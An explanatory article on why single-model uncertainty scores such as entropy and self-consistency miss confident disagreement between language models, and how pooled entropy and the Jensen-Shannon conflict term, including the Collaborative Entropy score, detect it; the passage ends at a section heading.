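# Confident disagreement between AI models: why single-model uncertainty misses it and how divergence measures detect it

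## Answer distributions, entropy and confidence

Confident disagreement occurs when several AI models each strongly favour one answer to a question, but their favoured answers differ. Suppose we ask two large language models, which are programs that generate text one word-piece (or token) at a time, in which year the United States entered the Second World War, and we repeat the question many times. Model A answers 1941 in 95% of its responses and 1942 in 5%. Model B answers 1942 in 95% and 1941 in 5%. Each model looks certain, but the United States entered the war in December 1941, so B is wrong, and a user who saw only B's responses would have no warning of the error.

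Uncertainty quantification is the branch of machine learning that tries to give each answer a score that is high when the answer is likely to be wrong. For language models, most of these scores come from one model's output alone. Some researchers, including Sun, Wu and colleagues in *CoE* (2026), have begun to score several models jointly, because single-model scores stay low when models are "confident but disagree". Both kinds of score start from the distribution of a model's answers.

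### From repeated samples to entropy

A language model can give different answers when asked the question about the war more than once. At each step of a response, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software running it draws one at random according to those probabilities. Counting the answers across repeated responses gives an estimate of the model's answer distribution, which is the probability it gives each possible answer. If 19 of 20 responses from model A give 1941 and one gives 1942, the estimated probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05.

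The estimate is rough when there are few samples. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) used ten responses per question. With that many, a model with A's distribution would answer 1941 every time in about 60% of runs. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) used fifty responses per question, which lowers the chance of a unanimous result to about 8%.

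Shannon entropy condenses an answer distribution into one number for its spread:

H = −Σ p(a) ln p(a)

The sum runs over the possible answers a. The quantity −ln p(a) is the surprise of seeing answer a, which is 0.051 for an answer with probability 0.95 and 2.996 for one with probability 0.05. Entropy is the average surprise, with each answer weighted by its own probability. For model A:

0.95 × 0.051 + 0.05 × 2.996 = 0.199 nats

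Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats (papers that use base 2 report bits, and 1 bit is 0.693 nats). Model B's entropy is also 0.199 nats, because the formula uses only the probabilities, not the years they belong to. Entropy is zero when every response gives the same answer and reaches its maximum, ln k, when k answers are equally likely. For two answers the maximum is 0.693 nats, so both models have less than a third of the maximum entropy.

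### Grouping answers by meaning

Free text is harder to count than years, because "1941", "In December 1941" and "The US joined the war in 1941, after Pearl Harbor" are three different strings that give the same answer. Entropy computed over strings would make model A look undecided when only its phrasing varies. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) therefore proposed grouping the responses by meaning and computing the entropy over the groups, and called the result semantic entropy. In their example, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 over the three strings and 0.33 after merging the two Paris responses into one group with probability 0.9.

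Farquhar and colleagues developed the method further in *Nature*. They sample responses, put two of them in the same semantic cluster if each implies the other in the context of the question, and add up the probabilities within each cluster. A language model judges whether the responses imply each other, with some errors. For models whose providers do not release token probabilities, they also describe a discrete variant that uses the share of samples in each cluster as that cluster's probability. It performed about as well. In the discrete form, the semantic entropy of model A is the 0.199 computed above.

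Self-consistency, the share of samples that give the most common answer, is a cruder summary of the same distribution. It is 0.95 for both A and B. The term originally named a technique for improving answers. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had a model write out many lines of reasoning for each problem and kept the most common answer. This raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on a set of school mathematics problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. They also found that accuracy tended to be higher when the majority was larger, and suggested using the size of the majority as an uncertainty estimate.

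When only two answers are possible, entropy and self-consistency always rank questions the same way, but with more answers the rankings can differ. A model that splits 60 to 40 between two years has the same self-consistency as one that gives 60% to a single year and 10% to each of four others, but the entropies are 0.67 and 1.23.

Three other single-model scores are common in the literature. Token entropy is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the next token, usually averaged over the response. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise per token, so it equals 1 when the model gave every token probability 1. Stated confidence is the number a model gives when asked how sure it is. The two token-based scores mix doubt about the answer with variation in wording, which is the problem semantic entropy was meant to solve. Stated confidence has a mixed record. In *Uncertainty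 Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested it on models that carry out tasks over as many as 50 steps, and it did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Entropy can be high for different reasons. Researchers usually distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which lies in the question or the data and which learning cannot remove, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and which more information would reduce. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, illustrates aleatoric uncertainty with a fair coin, since more training data would not let a model do better than 50% for heads. If a model gives several different years when asked when an obscure bridge opened, its uncertainty is epistemic, because the date is on record and the model could have learned it. Model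 B's uncertainty is also epistemic, because its question has a settled answer.

Uncertainty caused by ambiguous questions is harder to classify as aleatoric or epistemic. "When did the war begin?" has different answers for Poland and the United States, and a model that varies its answer may know all the relevant dates. This uncertainty looks aleatoric, since more historical knowledge would not remove it, but Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, point out that it becomes reducible once the system can ask the user which country was meant. Researchers who study several models commonly equate the spread within one model's samples with aleatoric uncertainty and the disagreement between models with epistemic uncertainty, as Sun and colleagues do.

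### Calibration

A self-consistency of 0.95 means that a model gives the same answer in 95% of samples, which need not equal the chance that the answer is right. A confidence score is calibrated if it matches that chance. In the standard example, from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), a calibrated model that makes 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 gets 80 of them right. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. To compute it, one sorts predictions into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages these gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin.

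Calibration describes a model's answers across a whole set of questions. Even if model B were perfectly calibrated, it would be wrong on one in twenty of the questions on which it is 95% consistent, and the question about the war could be one it gets wrong.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested whether language models are calibrated over meanings, so that a model that gives one meaning in 70% of its samples is right on 70% of such questions. Base models, which have learned only to predict text, were well calibrated when they answered directly. The paper attributes this to the training objective, because a model that is 70% confident and 60% accurate could lower its training loss by shifting some probability away from its favoured answers. Later training by reinforcement, which rewards good responses, does not penalise this mismatch, and the models that had gone through it, which are the kind most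 people use, were often overconfident.

A model's answers can agree closely and still often be wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, by then an old model, on graduate-level science questions with four options. In 77% of the entries, at least 80% of the samples agreed, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those entries. Newer systems show a milder form of this overconfidence in the confidence they state. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence in its answers and was right about 82% of the time, while Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the easier of two conditions. New releases do not reliably fix the problem, since *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found the worst calibration in Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's most recent models.

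### AUROC and selective prediction

For many purposes, an uncertainty score can be badly calibrated and still useful, as long as wrong answers tend to get higher scores than right ones. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures this tendency as the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as one half. A perfect uncertainty score has an AUROC of 1, and a random one has an AUROC of 0.5.

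Suppose model B answers ten questions, each with two possible answers, and we sample it 20 times per question. The answer it gives most often is right for seven questions and wrong for three. The table lists the questions from most to least uncertain, and question 7 is the one about the war.

| Question | Self-consistency | Entropy (nats) | Favoured answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.688 | wrong |
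| 2 | 0.60 | 0.673 | right |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.647 | wrong |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.611 | right |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.500 | right |
| 6 | 0.90 | 0.325 | right |
| 7 | 0.95 | 0.199 | wrong |
| 8, 9, 10 | 1.00 | 0 | right |

Pairing each of the three wrong answers with each of the seven right ones gives 21 pairs. The wrong answer to question 1 has higher entropy than all seven right answers, the one to question 3 has higher entropy than six, and the one to question 7 has higher entropy than three. The wrong answer therefore has the higher entropy in 16 of the 21 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.76. Real results are similar. Across 30 combinations of model and task, Farquhar and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.79 for semantic entropy, against 0.69 for an entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning.

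AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be fairly high even when calibration is very poor. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open conjectures in geometry that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle, and state a probability for each. On the 87 conjectures that remained after an audit, the average stated probability was 61.7%, but the model solved only nine (10.3%). The AUROC was still 0.714, because the model tended to give higher probabilities to the conjectures it solved. Nine successes are too few to estimate the AUROC precisely, but the ordering had practical value. The model solved 24% of the 17 conjectures with a stated probability of at least 75%, and 7% of the other 70.

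Selective prediction uses such an ordering by having a system answer only when its uncertainty score is below a threshold. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to work by Chow in 1970. Coverage is the fraction of questions the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. In the example, answering everything gives a coverage of 100% and a risk of 30%. Declining the three most uncertain questions removes two errors and one right answer, which leaves a coverage of 70% and a risk of one in seven, about 14%. Some papers instead report rejection accuracy, which is the accuracy on the remaining questions (here 86%), or its average over all thresholds, called AURAC. Unlike AUROC, AURAC also rises with the model's overall accuracy, so comparing it across models needs care.

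The best threshold depends on how heavily errors are penalized. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a scoring rule with a parameter τ, in which a right answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong one loses τ, and declining earns nothing. At τ = 0.8, answering all ten questions in the table scores 7 × 0.2 − 3 × 0.8 = −1.0. Declining the first three raises the total to +0.4. The best threshold for this table is stricter and leaves only questions 8, 9 and 10 answered, for a score of +0.6. It gives up four right answers, because any entropy cut-off loose enough to keep questions 4, 5 and 6 also keeps the confident wrong answer, 1942.

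## Why one model's confidence cannot show that models disagree

A second model can expose the mistake about 1942, because model A answers the same question with 1941 in 95% of its samples. Computing an uncertainty score for each model and combining the two, for example by taking their mean or maximum, would not reveal this disagreement. The combined score would be low, and it would be exactly as low if both models had answered 1941.

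### The relabelling argument

Suppose models A and B both give 1941 in 95% of their samples and 1942 in 5%. If B instead gave 1942 in 95% and 1941 in 5%, the models would contradict each other, but neither model's entropy would change.

| | A's probabilities for 1941 and 1942 | B's probabilities for 1941 and 1942 | Entropy of A | Entropy of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the swap | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.199 | 0.199 |
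| After the swap | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.95 | 0.199 | 0.199 |

This proof works for any number of answers. Let p be B's answer distribution, and let π be a relabelling that gives each answer a different new name. After the relabelling, B gives the answer π(a) with probability p(a). Its entropy is a sum of the same terms in a different order, so the value stays the same. Any function f(H_A, H_B) of the two entropies therefore also keeps its value, whether f is the mean, the maximum or a neural network. If we built many such before-and-after pairs and used f to separate agreement from conflict, the two cases in each pair would always tie.

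Self-consistency has the same defect, because relabeling the answers doesn't change the largest probability in a distribution. So do the gap between the two most common answers, the number of semantic clusters, and any other score that depends only on the list of probabilities. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines confidence as an estimate of the chance that a specific answer is correct, and uncertainty as the spread of belief over all possible answers. A self-consistency of 0.95 can serve as a confidence in this sense only if it is stored with its answer. A system that stores the number without the year cannot detect a conflict with another model's answer.

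Entropy can still help predict disagreement across a mixed set of questions. Models that hesitate between several answers will often favour different ones, so mean entropy and disagreement can be correlated. But entropy misses conflicts between two confident models. The argument does not apply to scores that compare both models' full distributions answer by answer, because these scores change when the swap moves B's probability for 1941 from 0.95 to 0.05.

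With only one model, the relabelling turns a right answer into a wrong one without changing the entropy. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, use the same question about the war as their illustration and call signals from within one model "blind to this case by construction". In their tests on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, a model's own token entropy detected its errors with a mean AUROC of 0.59. For OLMo-7B, the AUROC was 0.503, almost exactly chance. The models they tested were small, with at most 8 billion parameters.

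### Why more samples do not help

Drawing more samples from B only gives a more precise estimate of its answer distribution. After 20,000 samples, we would know very precisely that B gives 1942 in 95% of its responses. The random error in a small sample does not reveal the disagreement either, because the estimated entropies vary from run to run in the same way before and after the swap.

Taking a majority vote over more samples can make a wrong answer more likely. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time. The majority of 51 samples is then right only about 7% of the time. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) measured this effect on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for a small Qwen model and on 65.7% for a small Llama model.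 Overall accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because accuracy rose a lot on a few questions.

On many questions, a model gives the same answer every time it is sampled. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, drew 50 samples per question from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on multiple-choice questions with ten options. All 50 answers were the same on about 90% of the economics questions and slightly more than half of the business questions. The entropy is zero on all of these questions, so no entropy threshold can separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

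Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied the wrong answers in this group. They call a wrong answer a self-consistent error if 15 further samples all have the same meaning. On two sets of factual questions, semantic entropy separated ordinary, varying errors from right answers with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92, depending on the model and question set. For self-consistent errors, the AUROC was between 0.36 and 0.54. A value below 0.5 is to be expected because every self-consistent error has zero entropy over the samples that define it, while some right answers vary a little and so have higher entropy.

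Tan and colleagues also compared models ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer varying errors, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. As models improve, repeated sampling may therefore miss a growing share of their remaining errors. The models in the study are old, so the trend needs checking on newer ones.

A single model can still give some warning of an error through its internal activations. In the same study, a probe, which is a small classifier trained on these activations, detected self-consistent errors with an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.86. The relabelling argument does not cover activations because they carry information about the particular question and answer. But a probe requires access to the model's internals and a training set of answers marked right or wrong. It also estimates whether one answer is correct, so a system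 would still have to compare the answers to find out whether two models conflict.

### How much disagreement calibration allows

Calibration limits how often models can confidently disagree, but it does not rule this out, because it constrains averages over many questions. Even if B were calibrated, it could still give a wrong answer 95% of the time on a particular question.

To derive the limit, we call a model confident on a question if its self-consistency is at least c. We assume that each question has exactly one correct answer and that both models are calibrated above c, so each is wrong on at most a fraction 1 − c of the questions on which it is confident. Let s_A and s_B be the shares of all questions on which models A and B, respectively, are confident, and let d be the share on which both are confident but favour different answers.

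On every question counted in d, at least one of the models is confidently wrong. The share d therefore cannot exceed the share of questions on which A is confidently wrong plus the share on which B is. Calibration caps these at (1 − c)s_A and (1 − c)s_B, which gives

d ≤ (1 − c)(s_A + s_B)

If c = 0.95 and each model is confident on 60% of the questions, the bound is 0.05 × (0.6 + 0.6) = 0.06, or 6% of all questions.

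With 1,000 questions, each model is confident on 600 and may be wrong on up to 30 of those. If both models are confident on the same 600 questions, and each is wrong on a different 30, they disagree on 60, or one in ten. Each model is still calibrated at 95% confidence, because it is right on 570 of the 600. But on the 60 disputed questions, each model is right on only 30, so its 95% confidence badly overstates its accuracy there.

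The bound can also be used to test calibration without an answer key. Suppose the two models confidently disagree on 100 of the 1,000 questions. They must have made at least 100 errors among their 1,200 confident answers, or 8.3%, so at least one of them errs more often than the 5% that calibration permits. Confident disagreement on 6.5% of the questions would not be convincing evidence of miscalibration, since the standard error with 1,000 questions is about 0.75 percentage points. The test also requires each question to have a single correct answer, so ambiguous questions have to be left out.

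A pair of models can pass this test and still be badly calibrated, because making the same errors does not count as disagreeing. If a pair fails, finding the model at fault requires some true answers. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) develops a related idea for models that predict the probability of an event. If two such models differ by more than a chosen margin on a substantial share of cases, the recorded outcomes of those cases show that at least one model is wrong there and can be used to correct it.

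### Ding's audit of self-consistency

In July 2026, Ding tested how often a single model is confidently wrong. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course each drew 50 samples per question from models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, for a total of 265,000 samples on 394 questions. The questions came from GPQA Diamond and from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Several participants usually sampled the same question, so Ding could check whether an error recurred when someone else wrote the prompt.

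The experiments compared the smallest model, nano, with the mid-sized mini, then mini with and without instructions to reason step by step, and then mini with the full GPT-4.1. In all twelve combinations of condition and benchmark, self-consistency was positively correlated with whether the majority answer was right. The rank correlations ranged from 0.20 to 0.59 and were generally higher on AIME. The table gives the GPQA results, and its figures for plain mini come from the comparison with GPT-4.1.

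| Model on GPQA | Mean self-consistency | Majority answer right | Entries with self-consistency of at least 0.8 | Wrong among those entries | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nano | 0.76 | 40% | 50% | 50% | 0.21 |
| mini | 0.82 | 52% | 62% | 36% | 0.35 |
| mini, reasoning step by step | 0.79 | 58% | 59% | 28% | 0.38 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 48% | 77% | 48% | 0.20 |

GPT-4.1 gave the most consistent answers but was no more accurate than mini. It was confidently wrong on about 37% of all its GPQA entries (77% × 48%). Many of these errors recurred across runners. On 28% of the distinct questions, every runner who tested GPT-4.1 found it confidently wrong by a stricter criterion, which required at least 80% of the samples to agree and at most 30% of the samples to be correct.

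The runners had not recorded which version of each model they used, so Ding repeated the comparison with fixed versions from April 2025, using one prompt and 20 samples on 48 GPQA questions. GPT-4.1 again had the higher self-consistency, 0.89 against 0.82, though each model was right on 48% of the questions. The correlation with correctness was again lower for GPT-4.1 (0.35 against 0.41), but with so few questions that difference could easily be due to chance.

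Part of the agreement had little to do with the content of the answers. When Ding shuffled the order of the options on 48 questions, mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29% and GPT-4.1's from 46% to 39%. Both models chose option D too rarely, whatever it contained. A model with this kind of bias can repeat the same letter in every sample without strongly favoring any answer for its scientific content.

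Ding also ran three of Anthropic's Claude models on 48 GPQA questions, with ten samples per question. The largest, Claude Opus 4.7, reached a self-consistency of 0.8 on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those. The mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on only 20% of its high-agreement answers. Its correlation between agreement and correctness was 0.74, well above that of any GPT-4.1 model. This check was exploratory because Ding could not control the sampling settings or switch off the models' internal reasoning.

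The exact figure of 48% may not hold in other settings. The runners wrote their own prompts and may have shared code. Some GPQA questions also appear to be ambiguous or to have a wrong answer key, which inflates the count of confident errors. The main study covers one family of models on two hard benchmarks, and none of those models had the reasoning training that is now standard. GPT-4.1 is also several generations behind current frontier models.

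A re-analysis supports the general pattern. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, found that self-consistency predicted correctness with an AUROC between 0.61 and 0.85. They also tested whether wrong samples agree because a model has a fixed preference for a particular wrong answer to each question and draws its samples independently. In Ding's data, this assumption reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement among wrong samples on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME. In five newer models with downloadable weights, it reproduced nearly all of the agreement. If the assumption is right, extra samples mostly measure the same wrong preference more precisely.

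### Confident errors in newer models

Newer models are more accurate, and some are much better at indicating when they may be wrong. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) had models match writing samples to the ages of their authors. OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, had an average confidence of 0.86 and an accuracy of 0.25. GPT-5.6 Sol, released two years later, had an average confidence of 0.64 and an accuracy of 0.63, and it sometimes declined to guess. But DeepSeek V4, also a recent model, was still among the most confident and never declined.

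Factual questions show a similar change. Artificial Analysis' benchmark *AA-Omniscience v1.1* rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and gives zero for declining. The current leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, answers 79% of the questions correctly and has a net score of 67, which implies wrong answers on roughly 12%. Google's Gemini 4 models are more cautious. When they don't answer correctly, they give a wrong answer only 4% of the time and otherwise decline or answer in part.

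Models are still highly confident in many of the errors that remain. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-6-sol judged whether texts contained false or unsupported claims. Its confidence was at least 0.9 for 88% of all its decisions and for 69% of its wrong ones. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* reports a similar figure for six flagship models that had to find evidence among irrelevant documents. They stated at least 80% confidence in 120 of 167 wrong answers (72%). That share is a rough estimate, since it fell to about half under a provisional regrading.

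Those two results concern the confidence that a model reports. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) examines agreement among samples and tests reasoning models, which Ding's study did not. Alibaba's Qwen3 models can answer with or without a written chain of reasoning, so Althoubi compared the two modes within the same model, using two model sizes and five benchmarks. He measured how often two wrong samples for the same question gave the same answer. Reasoning raised this probability in all ten comparisons. For the larger model, it rose from 0.61 to 0.74 on GPQA and from 0.30 to 0.49 on a set of mathematics problems.

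Reasoning also made errors rarer. The share of questions on which fewer than half of the samples were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. Self-consistency remained a good score overall, with an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.94 when reasoning was on, slightly lower than when it was off. But when a reasoning model errs, its samples are more likely to agree on the same wrong answer.

*When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) gives the most detailed recent count. The study tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 800 financial questions and measured how consistent their answers were when the questions were altered, for example by reordering the options, changing the wording or adding irrelevant text. This is a stricter test than repeating one prompt. Of 23,170 observations, 20,792 had a consistency of at least 0.8, and 1,213 of those (5.8%) were wrong. Below that threshold,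 34% were wrong, so consistency clearly helped predict whether an answer was right. But the 1,213 consistent errors made up 60% of all errors, because nine in ten observations met the threshold.

The error rate of 5.8% is far below Ding's 48%. Much of the difference is probably due to the difficulty of the questions and the newer models. Each model was consistently wrong on about 5% of its observations. The first step of the calibration bound, which does not assume calibration, adds these shares, so the two models could still confidently disagree on up to about 11% of the observations. The actual share must be lower, because the models made some of the same errors.

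## Separating hesitation within models from conflict between them

To detect confident disagreement, a score has to compare the models' distributions answer by answer. One way is to average the distributions first. The pooled distribution gives answer a the probability

p̄(a) = Σ wᵢ pᵢ(a)

where pᵢ is the answer distribution of model i, and the weights wᵢ are non-negative and add up to 1. With K models and equal weights, each weight is 1/K. When models A and B both give 1941 in 95% of their samples, the pool also has probabilities 0.95 and 0.05, and its entropy is 0.199 nats. When B favours 1942 instead, the pool becomes 0.5 and 0.5, and its entropy rises to 0.693. The relabelling that left both models' own entropies unchanged more than triples the pooled entropy.

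High pooled entropy can come from conflict between the models or from uncertainty within each model, so it does not prove that they disagree. An exact identity splits the pooled entropy into one part for each source.

### Deriving the identity

The derivation starts from the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a distribution p lies from a distribution q:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) ln [p(a) / q(a)]

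This is the average extra surprise of someone who expects answers from q but receives them from p. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. For model i and the pool, the logarithm of the ratio separates into two terms:

KL(pᵢ‖p̄) = −Σ pᵢ(a) ln p̄(a) − H(pᵢ)

The next step is to take the weighted average over the models. In the first term, ln p̄(a) is the same for every model, so the weights only affect pᵢ(a), and Σ wᵢ pᵢ(a) is p̄(a) by definition. The first term therefore turns into −Σ p̄(a) ln p̄(a), which is the pooled entropy:

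Σ wᵢ KL(pᵢ‖p̄) = H(p̄) − Σ wᵢ H(pᵢ)

Moving the mean entropy to the other side gives the identity:

H(p̄) = Σ wᵢ H(pᵢ) + Σ wᵢ KL(pᵢ‖p̄)

The last sum is the generalized Jensen-Shannon divergence, or the conflict term for short. It is always finite because any answer with nonzero probability under a model with positive weight also has nonzero probability under the pool.

In the war example, the divergence of model A from the pool is

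0.95 × ln(0.95/0.5) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.5) = 0.610 − 0.115 = 0.495 nats

Model B's divergence is the same by symmetry, so the conflict term is 0.495. Adding the mean entropy of 0.199 gives the pooled entropy of 0.693, apart from rounding.

The conflict term is also a mutual information, which is the average amount that learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose we pick a model at random, with probability wᵢ for model i, and draw one answer from it. Our uncertainty about the answer is the pooled entropy before we learn which model we picked and, on average, the mean entropy afterwards. The conflict term is the difference between the two, so it measures how much the answer depends on which model we ask.

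Mutual information is symmetric, so the conflict term also measures how much we learn about which model gave an answer by seeing the answer. Before we see it, A and B are equally likely to be the source, so our uncertainty is 0.693 nats. If the answer is 1942, the probability that it came from B is 95%, and our uncertainty falls to 0.199 nats. If both models had the same distribution, we would learn nothing about the source from the answer, and the conflict term would be zero.

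*CUSP* (Yu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) applies the identity with equal weights to groups of models that answer questions about images. The paper also states that, for K models and J distinct answers, the conflict term cannot exceed the smaller of ln K and ln J, so the limit for two models is 0.693.

### Different situations with the same pooled entropy

Suppose A and B each answer 1941 half of the time and 1942 the other half. The pool has probabilities 0.5 and 0.5 and an entropy of 0.693. Each model's own entropy is also 0.693, so the conflict term is zero. If A instead always answers 1941 and B always answers 1942, the pool and its entropy stay the same, but each model's own entropy is zero, so the conflict term is 0.693.

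Pooled entropy is a reasonable measure of total uncertainty here, because in both situations an answer from a randomly chosen model is right at most half of the time. But it cannot distinguish hesitation within models from confident disagreement between them. A user of a single model can detect hesitation by sampling repeatedly, but repeated sampling does not reveal the disagreement, and in that case half of the users would receive a wrong answer every time.

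Ranking questions by pooled entropy can put confident disagreement below hesitation. If two models each split evenly among the same three answers, the pooled entropy is 1.099, compared with 0.693 for two models that are certain of different answers. The conflict term alone is also insufficient, because it is zero when all the models hesitate in the same way. A system should therefore report the two terms separately if its users need to know why the models are uncertain.

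### Collaborative Entropy

In March 2026, Sun and colleagues combined the same two ingredients in a score called Collaborative Entropy (CoE). They sort the responses of all K models into one shared set of semantic clusters and compute

CoE = (1/K) Σ H(pᵢ) + Σ wᵢ KL(pᵢ‖p̄)

where H(pᵢ) is the semantic entropy of model i. They describe the second term as an asymmetric KL divergence. That is true of each model's contribution, but the weighted average is the generalized Jensen-Shannon divergence from the identity above.

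With equal weights, the first term is the mean entropy in the identity, so CoE equals the pooled entropy. It is 0.693 both for the two hesitating models and for the two certain, opposed ones. The proposal is therefore useful in practice when its two terms are read separately, as Sun and colleagues do in describing four combinations. The table adds an example of each, with two equally weighted models.

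| Mean entropy | Conflict term | Description | Example | CoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low (0) | low (0) | "We are very sure" | A and B always answer 1941 | 0 |
| low (0) | high (0.693) | "Models are confident but disagree" | A always answers 1941, B always 1942 | 0.693 |
| high (0.693) | low (0) | "Multiple reasonable answers exist" | A and B both split evenly between 1941 and 1942 | 0.693 |
| high (0.693) | high (0.693) | "We do not know" | A splits evenly between 1939 and 1940, B between 1941 and 1942 | 1.386 |

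Some of these descriptions include more than we can infer from the numbers. Two models that always answer 1942 also belong in the first row, although both are wrong. In the third row, only one of the two answers is reasonable.

Whether a value is high also depends on the number of answers. The pooled entropy of J answers cannot exceed ln J, so with two answers the two terms sum to at most 0.693 and cannot both be close to that value. The example in the last row needs four answers. Yu and colleagues divide the pooled entropy and the conflict term by their respective maximum values. This makes questions with different numbers of answers easier to compare, but the rescaled numbers no longer satisfy the identity.

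Sun and colleagues prove three theorems about CoE. First, CoE is never negative, because neither entropy nor KL divergence can be. Second, it is zero exactly when every model puts all its probability on the same cluster. Third, when each model is fully certain, the mean entropy is zero and CoE consists only of the conflict term, which is zero if the models all give the same answer and positive otherwise. Making each model more certain can therefore remove the entropy term, but it cannot resolve a conflict between models.

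For fully certain models, the conflict term is the entropy of their vote. A certain model's divergence from the pool is −ln W, where W is the total weight of all the models that give its answer. The printed proof uses −ln wᵢ, which is correct only if no other model gives that answer. With three equally weighted models, the conflict term is 0.637 nats for a two-to-one vote and 1.099 nats for three different answers.

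The second and third theorems hold if every model has a positive weight, but the paper doesn't state this condition, and its definition allows a weight of zero. Suppose model A has weight 1 and always answers 1941, while model B has weight 0 and always answers 1942. The pool is then identical to A's distribution and CoE is zero, even though the models contradict each other.

Unequal positive weights cause a different problem. CoE weights the models equally in its first term but uses wᵢ in its second, so it no longer matches the identity. The difference is

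CoE − H(p̄) = Σ (1/K − wᵢ) H(pᵢ)

This difference is zero if the weights are equal or if all the models have the same entropy. Otherwise it can be large. Suppose A splits evenly between 1941 and 1942 and has weight 0.9, while B always answers 1941 and has weight 0.1. The pooled entropy is 0.688, but CoE is only 0.411, because its first term weights A's entropy by one half instead of 0.9.

CoE can also be too high. Suppose two models with weight 0.49 each are certain of opposite answers, and a third, with weight 0.02, splits evenly between them. CoE is 0.910, although no distribution over two answers can have an entropy above 0.693. Using wᵢ in both terms would fix this and make CoE equal to the pooled entropy for any weights. The mismatch in weights between the terms matters in practice because Sun and colleagues also propose a procedure that starts from equal weights and adjusts them.

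### Origins in opinion pools and committees

The mathematics predates language models. Yu and colleagues credit the pooled distribution to Stone's 1961 work on opinion pools, which are weighted averages of several experts' probability distributions. They credit the generalized Jensen-Shannon divergence to Lin, who defined it in 1991 for any number of weighted distributions.

Disagreement became a practical tool in active learning, where a system chooses which examples people label next. In *Query by Committee* (1992), Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky proposed training several models on the same data and requesting labels for the examples on which they disagreed most. McCallum and Nigam applied this to text classification in 1998. They measured disagreement by the average KL divergence from each committee member to the committee's mean, which is the conflict term with all models weighted equally.

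In 2011, Houlsby and colleagues gave the idea a Bayesian form, Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD). Its committee is the possible settings of one model's parameters, each weighted by how plausible it is given the training data. BALD selects examples on which plausible settings are individually confident but predict different labels, because those labels would reveal most about the parameters. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) point out in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that later researchers used BALD's measure of disagreement for a slightly different purpose, to measure uncertainty about the answer itself.

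In 2017, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell introduced deep ensembles, which extended committees to larger neural networks. A deep ensemble consists of several copies of a network, each trained from a different random starting point. Because training takes a lot of compute, most ensembles have only five to ten members. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes the entropy decomposition as standard for active learning, selective prediction and detecting inputs unlike the training data.

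Language models from different companies form a different kind of committee. The members of a deep ensemble come from one training procedure, and BALD weights its members by how plausible they are. Weighting separately developed language models equally is only a convention. The conflict term still measures how much the answer depends on which model we ask, but it can no longer be interpreted as Bayesian uncertainty about the right parameters.

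### The dispute over the word epistemic

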